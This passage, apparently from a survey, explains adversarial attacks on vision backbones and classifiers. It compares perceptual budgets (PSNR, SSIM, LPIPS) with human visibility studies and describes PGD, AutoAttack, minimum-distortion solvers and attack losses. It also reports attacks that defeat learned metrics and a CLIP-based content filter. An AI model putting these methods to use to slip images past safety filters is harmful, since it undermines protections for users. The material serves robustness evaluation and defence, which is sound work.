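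If an attacker brightens every pixel by 10 levels in a window with a mean of 120, 1 − SSIM is only 0.003 with the constants at their usual values. Random noise with an RMS of 10 has the same PSNR, 28 dB, but it gives a 1 − SSIM of 0.48 in a patch of sky with a standard deviation of 5 and 0.02 in foliage with a standard deviation of 50. An SSIM budget therefore allows brightness shifts and noise hidden in texture that a 40 dB PSNR budget excludes, and it can exclude fainter noise on smooth surfaces that the PSNR budget allows.

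SSIM can also be a poor measure of perceptual similarity. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of just 0.36 between a small photograph of a horse and a slightly transformed copy. Pictures of two different animals scored 0.89, higher than the 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy. A portrait and a version with another person's face scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 between the original portrait and a noisy copy.

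### Colour distance

Pixel norms also weight red, green and blue equally. Colour-difference formulas such as CIEDE2000 use the lightness, hue and saturation of two colours to estimate how different they look. An attacker can combine these differences over all pixels and use the result as L_x. Compared with a pixel norm, this allows larger shifts in strongly saturated colours and smaller ones in greys.

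Another kind of attack recolours whole regions smoothly instead of adding noise. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) measured how often people preferred an attacked image to the original, where 0.5 would mean no preference. For the recolouring attack, the rate was 0.476 and fell to 0.437 as the max-norm grew large. For an ordinary pixel attack, it fell from 0.497 to 0.332 when the max-norm rose to about a third of the full range. People thus accept a large pixel change more readily when it follows the contents of the picture. However, these rates don't measure whether people can see the change, since a recoloured photograph can look natural and still be visibly different from the original.

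### LPIPS and distances between network features

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, constrain attacks with LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It runs both images through a convolutional network and compares the activations inside. At every position in every layer, it scales the vector of channel values to length 1. It then divides each layer by the square root of its width times its height, and joins all the layers into one long vector φ(x). The distance is

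L_x = ‖φ(x) − φ(x_o)‖₂

The original LPIPS also weights the activations to match human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out. The constraint has no simple projection, so the attack is harder to solve than one constrained by a pixel norm.

One study compared attacks that add noise, change the image's JPEG representation, warp its geometry or recolour it. Pixel norms gave these attacks very different distances, whereas LPIPS gave similar ones. An LPIPS budget can therefore allow warps and recolourings that a strict pixel budget excludes.

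Conversely, an LPIPS budget excludes faint noise if it disturbs the network used to measure distance. The problem is worst when that network is also the one under attack. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this case on a classifier trained to resist perceptual attacks. Its accuracy stayed at 40% or more under their strongest attack when its own activations defined the distance. Accuracy fell to about 4% or less when a separate network, AlexNet, defined the distance and the budget was doubled to match AlexNet's larger distances.

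With a frozen backbone and a linear head, the gap between the bus and train logits is linear in the feature, so a feature change of Δz moves the gap by at most ‖w_bus − w_train‖ × ‖Δz‖. A budget on the backbone's own features would therefore directly limit how much an attack could change the gap, regardless of how the image looked. So a distance meant to represent human vision should come from a network other than the backbone.

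### What people notice

Sharif and colleagues tested whether two images always look alike when the norm of their difference is small. They asked 399 people, recruited online, to categorise 25 small images each. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images that the researchers had altered to mislead people as well as the network. Both kinds of altered image were at a similar distance from the originals.

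On handwritten digits, with between 4% and 5% of the pixels changed on average, people correctly labelled 95% of the unaltered images and 97% of the ordinary adversarial examples, but only 3% of the images altered to mislead people. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the corresponding figures were 93%, 89% and 57% with a Euclidean budget of 6, and 91%, 79% and 36% with a max-norm budget of 0.1. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) also altered digits within a norm bound so that people would change their label, and had 40 people judge them. On the digits where people did change their label, networks trained to be more robust matched people's labels less often, because that training makes a network give the same answer throughout the norm ball.

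These results show that a norm alone cannot guarantee similarity, but the budgets were very large. On 32 × 32 images, a Euclidean norm of 6 corresponds to 19.3 dB, and a max-norm of 0.1 corresponds to at least 20 dB. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether anyone can see a change at 40 dB.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured how much a photograph can change before people notice. Participants used the arrow keys to increase a change one step at a time and stopped when they first saw a difference. The study used three photographs and ten kinds of change, two of them adversarial. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

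Pixel norms don't match human vision, because people notice some kinds of change at a smaller norm than others. When 288 colour values were changed in a picture of a cat, participants needed a median of 62 levels to notice the change if the values were scattered, and 37 if they lay around the eyes. Colour also mattered. In a picture of a panda, the median was 57.5 levels when only the red channel of 288 pixels changed, and 31 when all three channels of 96 pixels changed. The number of changed values is the same within each comparison, so any norm that depends only on the sizes of the changes would predict equal thresholds.

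Sen and colleagues also rejected 1 − SSIM and the distance between a network's last-layer features as exact measures of visibility. The closest approximation they tested was the 3-norm, the cube root of the summed cubes of the changes, which lies between the Euclidean norm and the max-norm. That ranking is tentative because it is based on only three photographs.

Their measurements also give rough visibility thresholds in decibels. On a picture of a macaw, people first noticed noise from a PGD attack at a median Euclidean norm of 1,049, which is a PSNR of about 42 dB for the study's 299 × 299 images. Shifting every colour value by the same number of levels towards mid-grey became noticeable only at a norm of 4,402, or 29.5 dB. A careful viewer who can switch back and forth between versions may therefore detect adversarial noise at 40 dB, but would not notice a smooth change at the same PSNR.

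Laidlaw and colleagues made the comparison harder by showing participants two images for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asking whether they were the same. The study collected 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. People answered "different" for 4.1% of identical pairs, which gives a baseline for mistakes. The table lists the share of "different" answers for each attack at three budgets.

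| Attack and its three budgets | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-norm: 2, 4 and 8 grey levels | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| Euclidean norm: 600, 1,200 and 2,400 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Geometric warp: 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring: 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12 | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| LPIPS, projected-gradient attack: 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPIPS, Lagrangian attack: 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

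For 224 × 224 images, the Euclidean budgets correspond to about 44, 38 and 32 dB. At 38 dB people rarely noticed the change, and at 32 dB they noticed it about half the time. The attacks targeted classifiers hardened against them, so the noise may look different from noise made for an ordinary backbone.

In this study, each attack's average AlexNet LPIPS distance correlated with its visibility at r = 0.94, more strongly than the Euclidean norm or SSIM did. But this correlation is between averages, and the table shows how much variation remains. With the same LPIPS budget of 0.5, people noticed the Lagrangian attack three times as often as the projected-gradient attack. Part of this gap may arise because the projected-gradient attack is weaker and leaves some of its budget unused.

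### Attacks on the distance itself

A learned distance is a neural network, so an attacker can fool it in the same way as a classifier. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They used the metric to judge which of two candidate images is more similar to a reference image, and counted the answer as correct if it matched the one people chose. The attack alters the reference by at most 4/255. The images come from NIGHTS, which covers similarity in pose, colour or shape between high-resolution pictures, and BAPPS, which contains distorted versions of 64 × 64 patches.

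| Metric | NIGHTS (%) | NIGHTS, attacked (%) | BAPPS (%) | BAPPS, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP features | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| DINO features | 90.2 | 1.1 | 71.5 | 0.1 |
| DreamSim, tuned on NIGHTS | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS, an earlier robust metric | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 74.7 | 29.2 |

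Guessing would score 50%, so scores near zero mean the attacker can reverse almost every comparison. The same weakness affects filters that label a picture by its most similar known example. Under attacks of 8/255, one such filter, based on CLIP, recognised only 4.2% of pornographic test images, down from 91.6%.

When a metric like this serves as L_x, it may assign a large distance to an invisible change, which rules out some images the attacker could have used. More seriously, it may assign a small distance to a visible change, and an optimiser minimising task loss can find such cases. Croce and colleagues, for example, started from a plain grey image, maximised its CLIP similarity to a photograph, and got noise that looked nothing like the photograph.

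To fix this, the researchers train the image encoder further on attacked images, so that small pixel changes no longer change its features much. The resulting robust CLIP metrics kept most of their accuracy on NIGHTS under attack and were more accurate than ordinary CLIP on unaltered images. When they repeated the grey-image experiment with a robust CLIP, the result showed recognisable content from the photograph.

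This only partly answers the objection. Deciding whether a small distortion is visible is closer to the BAPPS task than to NIGHTS, and on BAPPS even the best robust metric tested scored about 30% under attack, which is worse than guessing. The training also relies on a pixel norm, since it teaches the features to ignore all changes within 4/255. Such a robust metric is useful for judging whether two pictures have similar content, but it isn't yet a dependable way to limit visible change.

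### What "perceptual" means in tests of frozen backbones

Pulfer and colleagues describe L_x as a perceptual distance, but their experiments fix the PSNR. Belousov and colleagues use the max-norm for both DINOv2 and PaliGemma. Pixel-based measures like these are common well beyond these two papers. Liang and colleagues noted in 2023 that RobustBench, a popular robustness leaderboard, ranked models only for the Euclidean norm and the max-norm. One practical reason they gave is that PGD needs a projection onto the allowed set, and most other distances have no formula for it. In this literature, "perceptual" usually means that the pixel changes are so small that the researchers expect few people to notice them.

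At about 40 dB, it is reasonable to expect that a casual viewer will not notice the change, and the victim seldom has the original for comparison. This expectation is much less reasonable for attacks that use the full 8/255, since participants in the one-second test noticed 39% of those changes.

The choice of measure makes little difference when judging an undefended backbone, because a 40 dB budget is enough to reduce classification accuracy to zero, but it matters a great deal when judging a defence. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier on a 100-class subset of ImageNet to resist max-norm attacks, and it kept 55.7% accuracy at a budget of 4/255. Its accuracy was only 4.6% under a geometric warp that people noticed slightly more often than the max-norm attack (17% of the time versus 11%).

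## How is the constrained problem solved in practice?

No formula gives the best altered image for a deep network, so attackers search for it numerically. The standard method for the budget form is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t − α · sign(∇_x L_c(g(f(x_t)); c_o)) )

Here x_t is the candidate image after t steps and α is the step size. If a step leaves the allowed set, the projection Π moves the image to the nearest point in the set.

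### One step on a backbone and a head

This example reuses the bus photograph, with a ViT-S/14 backbone and a linear head on the class token. The logits for bus, train and car are 5, 3 and 1, and L_c is the probability margin.

1. **Forward pass.** The attacker runs the image through f and g and gets a margin of 0.75.
2. **Gradient through the head.** The derivatives of the margin with respect to the three logits are 0.217, −0.205 and −0.012. Weighting the head's vectors with them gives 0.217 w_bus − 0.205 w_train − 0.012 w_car, a direction of 384 numbers in feature space.
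3. **Gradient through the backbone.** Backpropagation carries this direction back through the 12 blocks to the pixels, which yields 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value.
4. **Signed step.** Every colour value moves by α against the sign of its gradient, however small the gradient is.
5. **Projection.** For a max-norm budget, the attacker clips each value to within ε of the original and then to the valid range.

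Freezing the backbone doesn't block these gradients. However, code for training a head on frozen features usually turns off gradient tracking while the backbone runs, to save memory. An attacker who reuses that code has to turn tracking back on to get the pixel gradient. The feature attack of Pulfer and colleagues blocks gradients only for the original image's features and the average feature they subtract, both of which stay fixed during the attack.

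After the last step, the attacker tests the saved file, since rounding can undo a change. Other steps can also make the returned image differ from the one the solver scored. For example, the algorithm printed in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps the image with the best loss and clips it to the valid pixel range only at the end, so the clipped image may have a worse loss than the recorded one.

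### Step size and total reach

The step size and the number of steps together limit how far a pixel can move. This limit varies greatly across published settings. The table gives distances in grey levels out of 255.

| Settings | Max-norm cap | Step | Steps | Longest path of one value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulfer and colleagues | 8 | 0.10 | 50 | 5.1 (0.64 × cap) |
| Belousov and colleagues | 3 | 0.24 | 50 | 12 (4 × cap) |
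| Xie and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 | from 16 down to 0, twice | 100 | about 800 (100 × cap) |

With the settings of Belousov and colleagues, the change to a pixel can reach its cap, cross to the opposite cap and still have steps left. Xie and colleagues begin with steps so large that a single one spans the whole allowed range, then shrink them along a cosine curve so that the search explores first and refines later. They run this schedule once over the first 25 steps and again over the remaining 75.

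Pulfer and colleagues cap the change to each value at 8/255, or about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. Their attack takes fifty signed steps of 0.0004, which move a value by at most 0.02, so the cap never has any effect and can't be what holds the image at 40 dB. They call 40 dB a target but don't say how the attack meets it.

A PSNR of 40 dB could result from the step size alone. Fifty steps of 0.0004 can change a value by at most 0.02, and 40 dB means an RMS change of half that, 0.01. If every value moved in the same direction at every step, the result would be 34 dB, and if the directions were random, it would be about 51 dB. A real attack should land in between. But the same paper also reports attacks at 32 dB, which need an RMS change of 0.025, more than these steps can produce. So the researchers must have changed the settings between experiments or rescaled the finished change. Rescaling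 is easy, since at 224 × 224 pixels, multiplying δ by 3.88/‖δ‖₂ gives 40 dB before clipping and rounding.

The printed algorithm has a second problem: its gradient step has no sign function. Followed literally, it would never leave the original image, where it starts. The candidate's features there equal the reference features, so their cosine similarity is at its maximum of 1 and the gradient is zero. Signed steps escape this point because floating-point error leaves tiny non-zero values in the gradient, and the sign function turns each of them into a full step.

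Even if the attack started from a slightly altered image, unsigned steps would be far too short. A small gradient step moves the image by α‖∇‖ and lowers the loss by about α‖∇‖², and cosine similarity can fall by at most 2. Fifty steps could therefore cover a Euclidean distance of at most √(50 × 0.0004 × 2) = 0.2, whereas a PSNR of 40 dB corresponds to a distance of 3.88. At a distance of 0.2, the PSNR is about 66 dB, and rounding would erase most of the change. The experiments therefore almost certainly used signed or otherwise normalised steps, as PGD implementations usually do. The version that Pulfer and colleagues published at a CVPR workshop has the same settings and unsigned step.

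This casts little doubt on their main result, since the attack left no image correctly classified, but it makes the experiments harder to repeat. It also leaves open whether a less restricted solver would have lowered the segmentation score further, as that score did not reach zero.

### Restarts and adaptive steps

PGD finds a different image from each starting point, and some of these raise the task loss much less than others. Attackers therefore often run PGD several times, each time from a random image within the budget, and keep the result with the highest loss.

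The step size also needs tuning, and Liang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that PGD is sensitive to it. Auto-PGD sets the step size automatically, starting with a large step and reducing it when progress stalls. It also adds momentum, so each update continues part of the previous one. The user sets only the number of iterations.

AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with FAB, a minimum-distortion attack, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Xie and colleagues note that AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the model took to train.

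An ensemble can help because different solvers fail on different images. On an ImageNet-100 classifier with a Euclidean budget of 4.7, Liang and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 42.4% with the best single combination of solver and loss. Pooling the successes of two solvers, each run with two losses, lowered it to 40.5%. On CIFAR-10, pooling lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points under the Euclidean norm and 0.5 under the max-norm, so a single good solver does nearly as well there.

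### What momentum and transformed copies average

Two popular variants of PGD replace the gradient with an average. MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, keeps a running sum of the gradients from earlier steps and moves along the sign of that sum, which steadies the direction. SIA, the structure invariant attack, makes several copies of the image at each step, divides them into blocks, and randomly resizes, flips, rotates or adds noise to each block. It then averages the gradients of all the copies, so each step requires one forward and backward pass per copy.

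Averaging makes the altered image less specific to one exact network and input. The table shows the drawbacks and benefits. The first three result columns come from Belousov and colleagues, who attacked a DINOv2 ViT-S with its heads, with distortion capped at 3/255. The last column comes from Pulfer and colleagues, who made images at 32 dB against iBOT, another self-supervised encoder, and tested them on a DINOv2 ViT-B. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

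| Solver | Accuracy (%) | Segmentation (mIoU) | Accuracy if the altered image is mirrored (%) | Accuracy on DINOv2, images made for iBOT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.00 | 10.50 | 31.45 | 83.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.00 | 13.48 | 6.29 | 69.4 |
| SIA | 0.39 | 21.26 | 1.18 | 42.1 |

Plain PGD is the strongest of the three attacks when the attacker has the exact system, and on segmentation it beats SIA by more than 10 points. The order reverses when the image or the network differs from the one the attacker used. SIA is the strongest only in this second case, though it is often described as the strongest overall. Using SIA to test an undefended frozen backbone against white-box attacks would therefore overstate the backbone's robustness.

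### Solvers for the smallest successful change

The minimum-distortion form has a simple objective, but its constraint is hard to handle because the image has to cross a decision boundary that the network defines. Liang and colleagues describe two ways to deal with this. One penalises failure to cross the boundary, and the other replaces the boundary with a flat approximation.

Carlini and Wagner's attack, from 2016, uses a penalty. In the notation used here, it minimises

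L_x + w · max(L_c − τ, 0)

This penalty works better than a plain weighted sum of the two losses because it is zero once the attack succeeds. In the earlier example with three images, minimizing the plain sum could never select image B, which had a distortion of 3 and a margin of −0.1. With τ = 0, the new objective is 0.7w for the original, 3 for B and 4 for C, so B minimizes it for every w above about 4.3.

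The solver stays near the original image if w is too small, but if w is too large, the penalty outweighs the distortion term and the solver may change the image more than necessary. The attack therefore searches over w, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success, and keeps the least distorted image that worked. Each value of w needs a full optimisation run, which is one reason Xie and colleagues say the attack takes a lot of computation.

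DeepFool (2015) instead approximates the boundary by treating the margin as linear around the current image, then jumps to where that linear approximation reaches zero. In the earlier two-pixel example, where the margin is linear, a single jump lands exactly on the boundary. Real boundaries curve, so the solver computes a new gradient after each jump and repeats. This is Newton's method for finding a root, and it works best when the function is close to linear. Suppose the logits of two classes differ by 2 and the gap closes by 1 per unit of distortion. Linearising the logit margin gives the correct distance of 2, but linearising the probability margin gives 3.6 because softmax is nearly flat at the start.

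A series of such jumps can end at a boundary point that is farther from the original image than necessary. To counter this, FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack) keeps pulling the search back towards the original. It also accounts for the valid pixel range in each jump.

Pintor and colleagues' 2021 fast minimum-norm attack treats the distortion budget as an unknown. It takes gradient steps within the current budget, shrinking the budget when the image fools the classifier and enlarging it when the image doesn't, so a single run replaces a binary search over budgets.

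These solvers can agree on average and still be unreliable on single images. Liang and colleagues compared FAB with their solver PWCF under Euclidean distance. The mean radius on CIFAR-10 was 1.02 for FAB and 1.00 for PWCF, and on ImageNet-100 it was 6.75 for FAB and 6.71 for PWCF. But the difference between the two solvers on the same image had a standard deviation of 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on ImageNet-100. Since neither solver can find a radius smaller than the true one, at least one of them must have found a radius well above it on many images.

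### Projection when the distance is a network

Projection is easy for the usual pixel norms. For the max-norm, it means clipping each value of δ separately. For Euclidean distance, the attacker scales δ down to the allowed length. The Euclidean case is slightly harder when pixels must also stay in the valid range. Liang and colleagues clip the image to that range and then scale δ down, which always gives an allowed image, though not necessarily the nearest one. Scaling can't push a pixel back out of range, because it moves each pixel towards its original value, which is valid.

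With LPIPS, the attacker would have to solve another optimisation problem through a deep network to find the nearest allowed image, and the allowed set may have a very irregular shape. Moving back along the straight line to the original image eventually gives an allowed image, but it can undo much of the attack's progress.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed two kinds of solver for this case. One linearises the network and projects onto the approximate constraint. The other, their Lagrangian attack, replaces the constraint with a penalty on any distance beyond ε. A faster variant of this attack works the same way with less computation.

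PWCF takes a third route. Liang and colleagues hand the problem to PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained problems that needs gradients almost everywhere but no projection. It estimates the curvature of the problem from successive gradients and chooses each step length by a line search. Three changes made it practical for images:

- An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 301,056 limits on its pixel values, a lower and an upper one for each. PWCF folds them into one constraint, which says that the Euclidean norm of all violations must be zero.
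- It caps the task loss just beyond the point of success, since otherwise the solver keeps improving the loss and neglects the budget.
- It begins with short runs from ten random starts and continues only from the most promising one.

They tested all these solvers with an LPIPS budget of 0.5 on the ImageNet-100 validation set, against a classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained to resist perceptual attacks. Every radius that PWCF had found on a sample of 85 images was far below 0.5, so a good solver should succeed almost every time. An image counts as a "success" only if it fools the classifier and stays within the budget. Cross-entropy here is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability.

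| Solver | Success with cross-entropy (%) | Over budget (%) | Success with logit margin (%) | Over budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearise and project | 25.5 | 5.4 | 38.5 | 0.0 |
| Lagrangian | 80.5 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| Fast Lagrangian | 3.5 | 73.8 | 56.8 | 41.6 |
| PWCF | 93.6 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.0 |

Using only the linearised projection would have made the classifier look fairly robust, although an attack exists for every image. PWCF is slow. For the budget form with pixel norms, it can take about ten times as long as Auto-PGD, and its results are no better on average. It is useful for unusual distances and as a check, but much less so as a replacement for PGD under the max-norm.

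### Runs that stop too early

PGD and its relatives normally stop after a fixed number of iterations. AutoAttack's default for Auto-PGD and FAB is 100 per run, with five random restarts. Liang and colleagues let both solvers run for 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 iterations on 85 ImageNet-100 images, and recorded when each run found its best value, which varied widely between images. Many runs were still improving after 100 iterations, and some may have needed more than the longer limits allowed.

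How much this matters depends on the measure. Robust accuracy changes only when the margin crosses zero, so improving the attack on an image that already fools the classifier makes no difference. A robustness radius shrinks with every improvement. Segmentation and depth error should also keep changing, since each further decrease in the task loss can mean more damage. Fifty steps may be plenty for measuring classification accuracy on an undefended DINOv2, which the attack reduces to zero anyway, but too few for a fair estimate of the lowest possible mIoU.

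PWCF instead stops when the image is close to a stationary point and nearly satisfies the constraints, or when it reaches an iteration limit. If it reaches the limit, it reports how far it was from meeting both conditions, so the user can decide whether to continue. This is an improvement, but a stationary point may not be a good solution. In a feature attack, for example, the starting image is a stationary point even though no image has a worse loss.

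### Signs of a failed optimisation

A failed attack and a robust model produce the same number, a high robust accuracy. Several checks can tell them apart.

One way to check an attack is to change the loss and keep everything else the same. On a CIFAR-10 network with 90.8% clean accuracy and a max-norm budget of 0.03, Liang and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 88.7% when PWCF used cross-entropy and 68.2% when it used the logit margin. They attribute the gap to the badly scaled gradients of cross-entropy, which upset the balance between the loss and the constraints. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, would also have exposed the problem. It lowered accuracy to 71.6%, and a gradient attack that does worse than random search has almost certainly gone wrong.

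A result is equally suspicious when an attacker who knows less does better. In the transfer experiment by Pulfer and colleagues, PGD with the task loss reduced iBOT's accuracy to 5.5%, while PGD on the features alone, without the head, reduced it to 0.1% at the same distortion of 32 dB. The images from the feature attack were also within the task-specific attack's budget, so a solver that found the lowest margin within that budget would have done at least as well. The same happened with segmentation on the DINOv2 ViT-B at 40 dB, where the task-specific attack reduced mIoU to 8.9 and a feature attack on the patch tokens reduced it to 7.5. This case is less clear-cut because a segmentation loss only approximates mIoU.

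Increasing the budget also tests the solver. The lowest task loss v(ε) cannot rise as ε grows, because every image allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. If accuracy levels off well above zero while the budget keeps growing, the solver is failing, since a large enough budget lets the attacker replace the photograph with a picture of something else.

The record of the run also helps. A loss that is still falling at the last step calls for more iterations, and a loss that never changes suggests a zero gradient or disabled gradient tracking. If different random starts end at very different losses, one start isn't enough. A high success rate means little without a measurement of the saved files' distortion. With cross-entropy, for example, almost three quarters of the fast Lagrangian attack's images were over budget.

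## Which loss best makes a classifier fail?

In the CIFAR-10 test of PWCF, changing only the loss shifted a classifier's measured robust accuracy by 20 points. An attacker wants a wrong answer, but that goal has no useful gradient, because a score of 1 for the original class and 0 for any other stays the same under almost every small change to the pixels. Attackers therefore minimise a smoother substitute. The common substitutes differ in which logits they move and how strongly.

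### Five losses in one sign convention

Let o be the original class and m the strongest other class. The logits in descending order are z_π1, z_π2, z_π3 and so on. The attacker minimises every formula in the table.

| Loss | Formula | Is zero the decision boundary? | Effect of doubling all logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin | p_o − p_m | Yes | New value, new gradient direction |
| Logit margin | z_o − z_m | Yes | Value doubles, same direction |
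| Cross-entropy | log p_o | No | New value, new direction |
| Targeted cross-entropy | −log p_t | No | New value, new direction |
| Difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) | (z_o − z_m) / (z_π1 − z_π3) | Yes | None |

Adding the same number to every logit changes none of the five losses. Only DLR is also unaffected by rescaling the logits, which is why Croce and Hein included its denominator when they proposed it in 2020.

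The probability margin, the example that Pulfer and colleagues give, always lies between −1 and 1. The logit margin has no such limits, as Kanai and colleagues point out, so a solver can keep lowering it long after the answer has changed. Carlini and Wagner therefore cap it with a confidence constant κ ≥ 0:

L_c = max(z_o − z_m, −κ)

Once the winning class leads by κ, the loss is constant and its gradient is zero. With κ = 0, the attack stops at the decision boundary. A larger κ leaves some margin for effects such as rounding when the file is saved.

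Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −log p_o, where p_o is the probability the classifier gives the original class. An attacker maximises this loss by lowering p_o, but the loss value alone often can't show whether the attack has worked. When the original class ties with another for the highest probability, p_o can be anything from 1/K to 1/2, where K is the number of classes. For the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, that range is 0.05 to 0.5.

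Cross-entropy can even rank a failed attack above a successful one. Suppose two images are within the budget, one with probabilities of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32 for bus, train and car, and the other with 0.45, 0.46 and 0.09. Only the second fools the classifier, but the first has the lower p_o and therefore the lower loss. All three margins rank the two images correctly.

Targeted cross-entropy raises the probability of a chosen class t. Xie and colleagues use it in an untargeted attack by setting t = m, where m is the most probable incorrect class.

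### How the gradients are related

The pixel gradient of any of these losses is a weighted sum of the logits' pixel gradients:

∇L_c = Σ_k (∂L_c/∂z_k) ∇z_k

With a linear head, the gradient of the class-k logit with respect to the input is ∇z_k = J(x)ᵀ w_k, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the backbone's features and w_k is the head's weight vector for class k. The loss therefore determines only the K coefficients that combine these weight vectors, and backpropagation through the frozen backbone works the same way for every loss.

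For softmax, the derivative of log p_i with respect to z_k is 1 − p_k if k = i and −p_k otherwise. This gives the two cross-entropy gradients, with t = m in the second:

∇ log p_o = (1 − p_o)∇z_o − Σ_{k≠o} p_k ∇z_k

∇(−log p_m) = −(1 − p_m)∇z_m + Σ_{k≠m} p_k ∇z_k

A step against the first gradient lowers the original logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its class's probability. A step against the second raises the strongest competing logit and lowers all the rest.

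Adding the two losses gives the logit margin, because the softmax denominator cancels:

log p_o − log p_m = z_o − z_m

The gradient of the sum is ∇z_o − ∇z_m, with no terms for the other classes. Xie and colleagues point out this identity and a similar one for the probability margin. Since ∇p = p ∇ log p,

∇(p_o − p_m) = p_o ∇ log p_o + p_m ∇(−log p_m)

So the logit margin gives the two cross-entropy gradients equal weight, and the probability margin weights them by p_o and p_m. Writing the second identity out in full gives

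∇(p_o − p_m) = p_o ∇z_o − p_m ∇z_m − (p_o − p_m) Σ_k p_k ∇z_k

When the classifier is very confident, the gradient of the probability margin is close to the cross-entropy gradient, except that the strongest competitor has about twice the weight. As the image approaches the boundary, p_o − p_m goes to zero and the last term disappears, so the gradient points in the same direction as that of the logit margin. An attack using the probability margin therefore pushes toward several competing classes at first and concentrates on one near the end.

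This matters most when there are many classes. If p_o = 0.5, p_m = 0.05 and 998 other classes share the remaining 0.45, the strongest competitor gets 10% of the total upward push on competitors' logits with cross-entropy, 26% with the probability margin and 100% with the logit margin. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), a paper on attacks without gradients, uses the term "class drift" for the problem with cross-entropy, which lowers the original class's probability without directing the freed probability to a particular class. The logit margin avoids drift but can lock onto the current runner-up too early.

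For DLR before success, let a, b and c be the largest, second and third logits. The quotient rule gives derivatives of

(b − c)/(a − c)², −1/(a − c) and (a − b)/(a − c)²

with respect to a, b and c. The third derivative is positive, so a step against the gradient also lowers the third logit. This widens the denominator and reduces the loss without bringing the image any closer to the boundary.

### The same losses on two sets of logits

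Take logits of 2, 1 and −1, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035.

| Loss | Value | Derivatives for the three logits |
|---|---|---|
| Probability margin | 0.446 | 0.391, −0.375, −0.016 |
| Logit margin | 1 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Cross-entropy | −0.349 | 0.295, −0.260, −0.035 |
| Targeted cross-entropy | 1.349 | 0.705, −0.741, 0.035 |
| DLR | 0.333 | 0.222, −0.333, 0.111 |

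The values and derivatives in the two cross-entropy rows add up to those in the logit margin row. Multiplying the first cross-entropy row's derivatives by 0.705 and the second's by 0.260, then adding them, gives the derivatives of the probability margin. Each row's derivatives sum to zero because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change any of the losses.

All five losses lower the first logit and raise the second, but they differ in their effect on the third. Cross-entropy and the probability margin raise it, targeted cross-entropy and DLR lower it, and the logit margin does not change it.

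Now take a confident prediction, with logits of 20, 5 and 0.

| Loss | Value | Derivatives for the three logits |
|---|---|---|
| Probability margin | 0.9999994 | 6.14 × 10⁻⁷, −6.12 × 10⁻⁷, −0.02 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Logit margin | 15 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Cross-entropy | −3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁷, −3.06 × 10⁻⁷, −0.02 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Targeted cross-entropy | 15.0 | 1.0, −1.0, 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| DLR | 0.75 | 0.0125, −0.05, 0.0375 |

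The derivatives of the probability margin and of untargeted cross-entropy have shrunk to less than a millionth. Targeted cross-entropy also uses probabilities, but its derivatives have not shrunk this much because the target class's probability is still far from 1. DLR's problem here is instead that its derivative for the third logit is three times as large as its derivative for the original class.

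### The scale of the logits is partly arbitrary

Multiplying all logits by the same positive number never changes the predicted class, but it changes the direction of the cross-entropy gradient. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, applies such a scaling. It classifies an image by comparing it with a text for each class, and its logits are the cosine similarities divided by a temperature, which is typically 0.01 according to *ATAC* (2025), a paper on defending CLIP.

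Suppose the similarities are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. At a temperature of 0.01, the logits are 30, 25 and 20, and more than 99% of cross-entropy's upward push on the competitors' logits goes to the runner-up. At a temperature of 1, the push would be split almost equally between the two competitors. An attacker with white-box access can compute the loss at any temperature, regardless of the one the deployed system uses.

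A defence can also look stronger than it is because of how its training shapes the logits. Kanai and colleagues tested adversarial training methods that give more weight to images near the decision boundary. Most did better than conventional adversarial training against PGD with cross-entropy but worse against AutoAttack. Their logit margins clustered near zero. Earlier researchers had found the same weakness in several such methods by rescaling the logits before the attack.

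### Signed steps and rounding error

Because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, a gradient of 10⁻⁷ should give the same step as a gradient of 1 if both point the same way.

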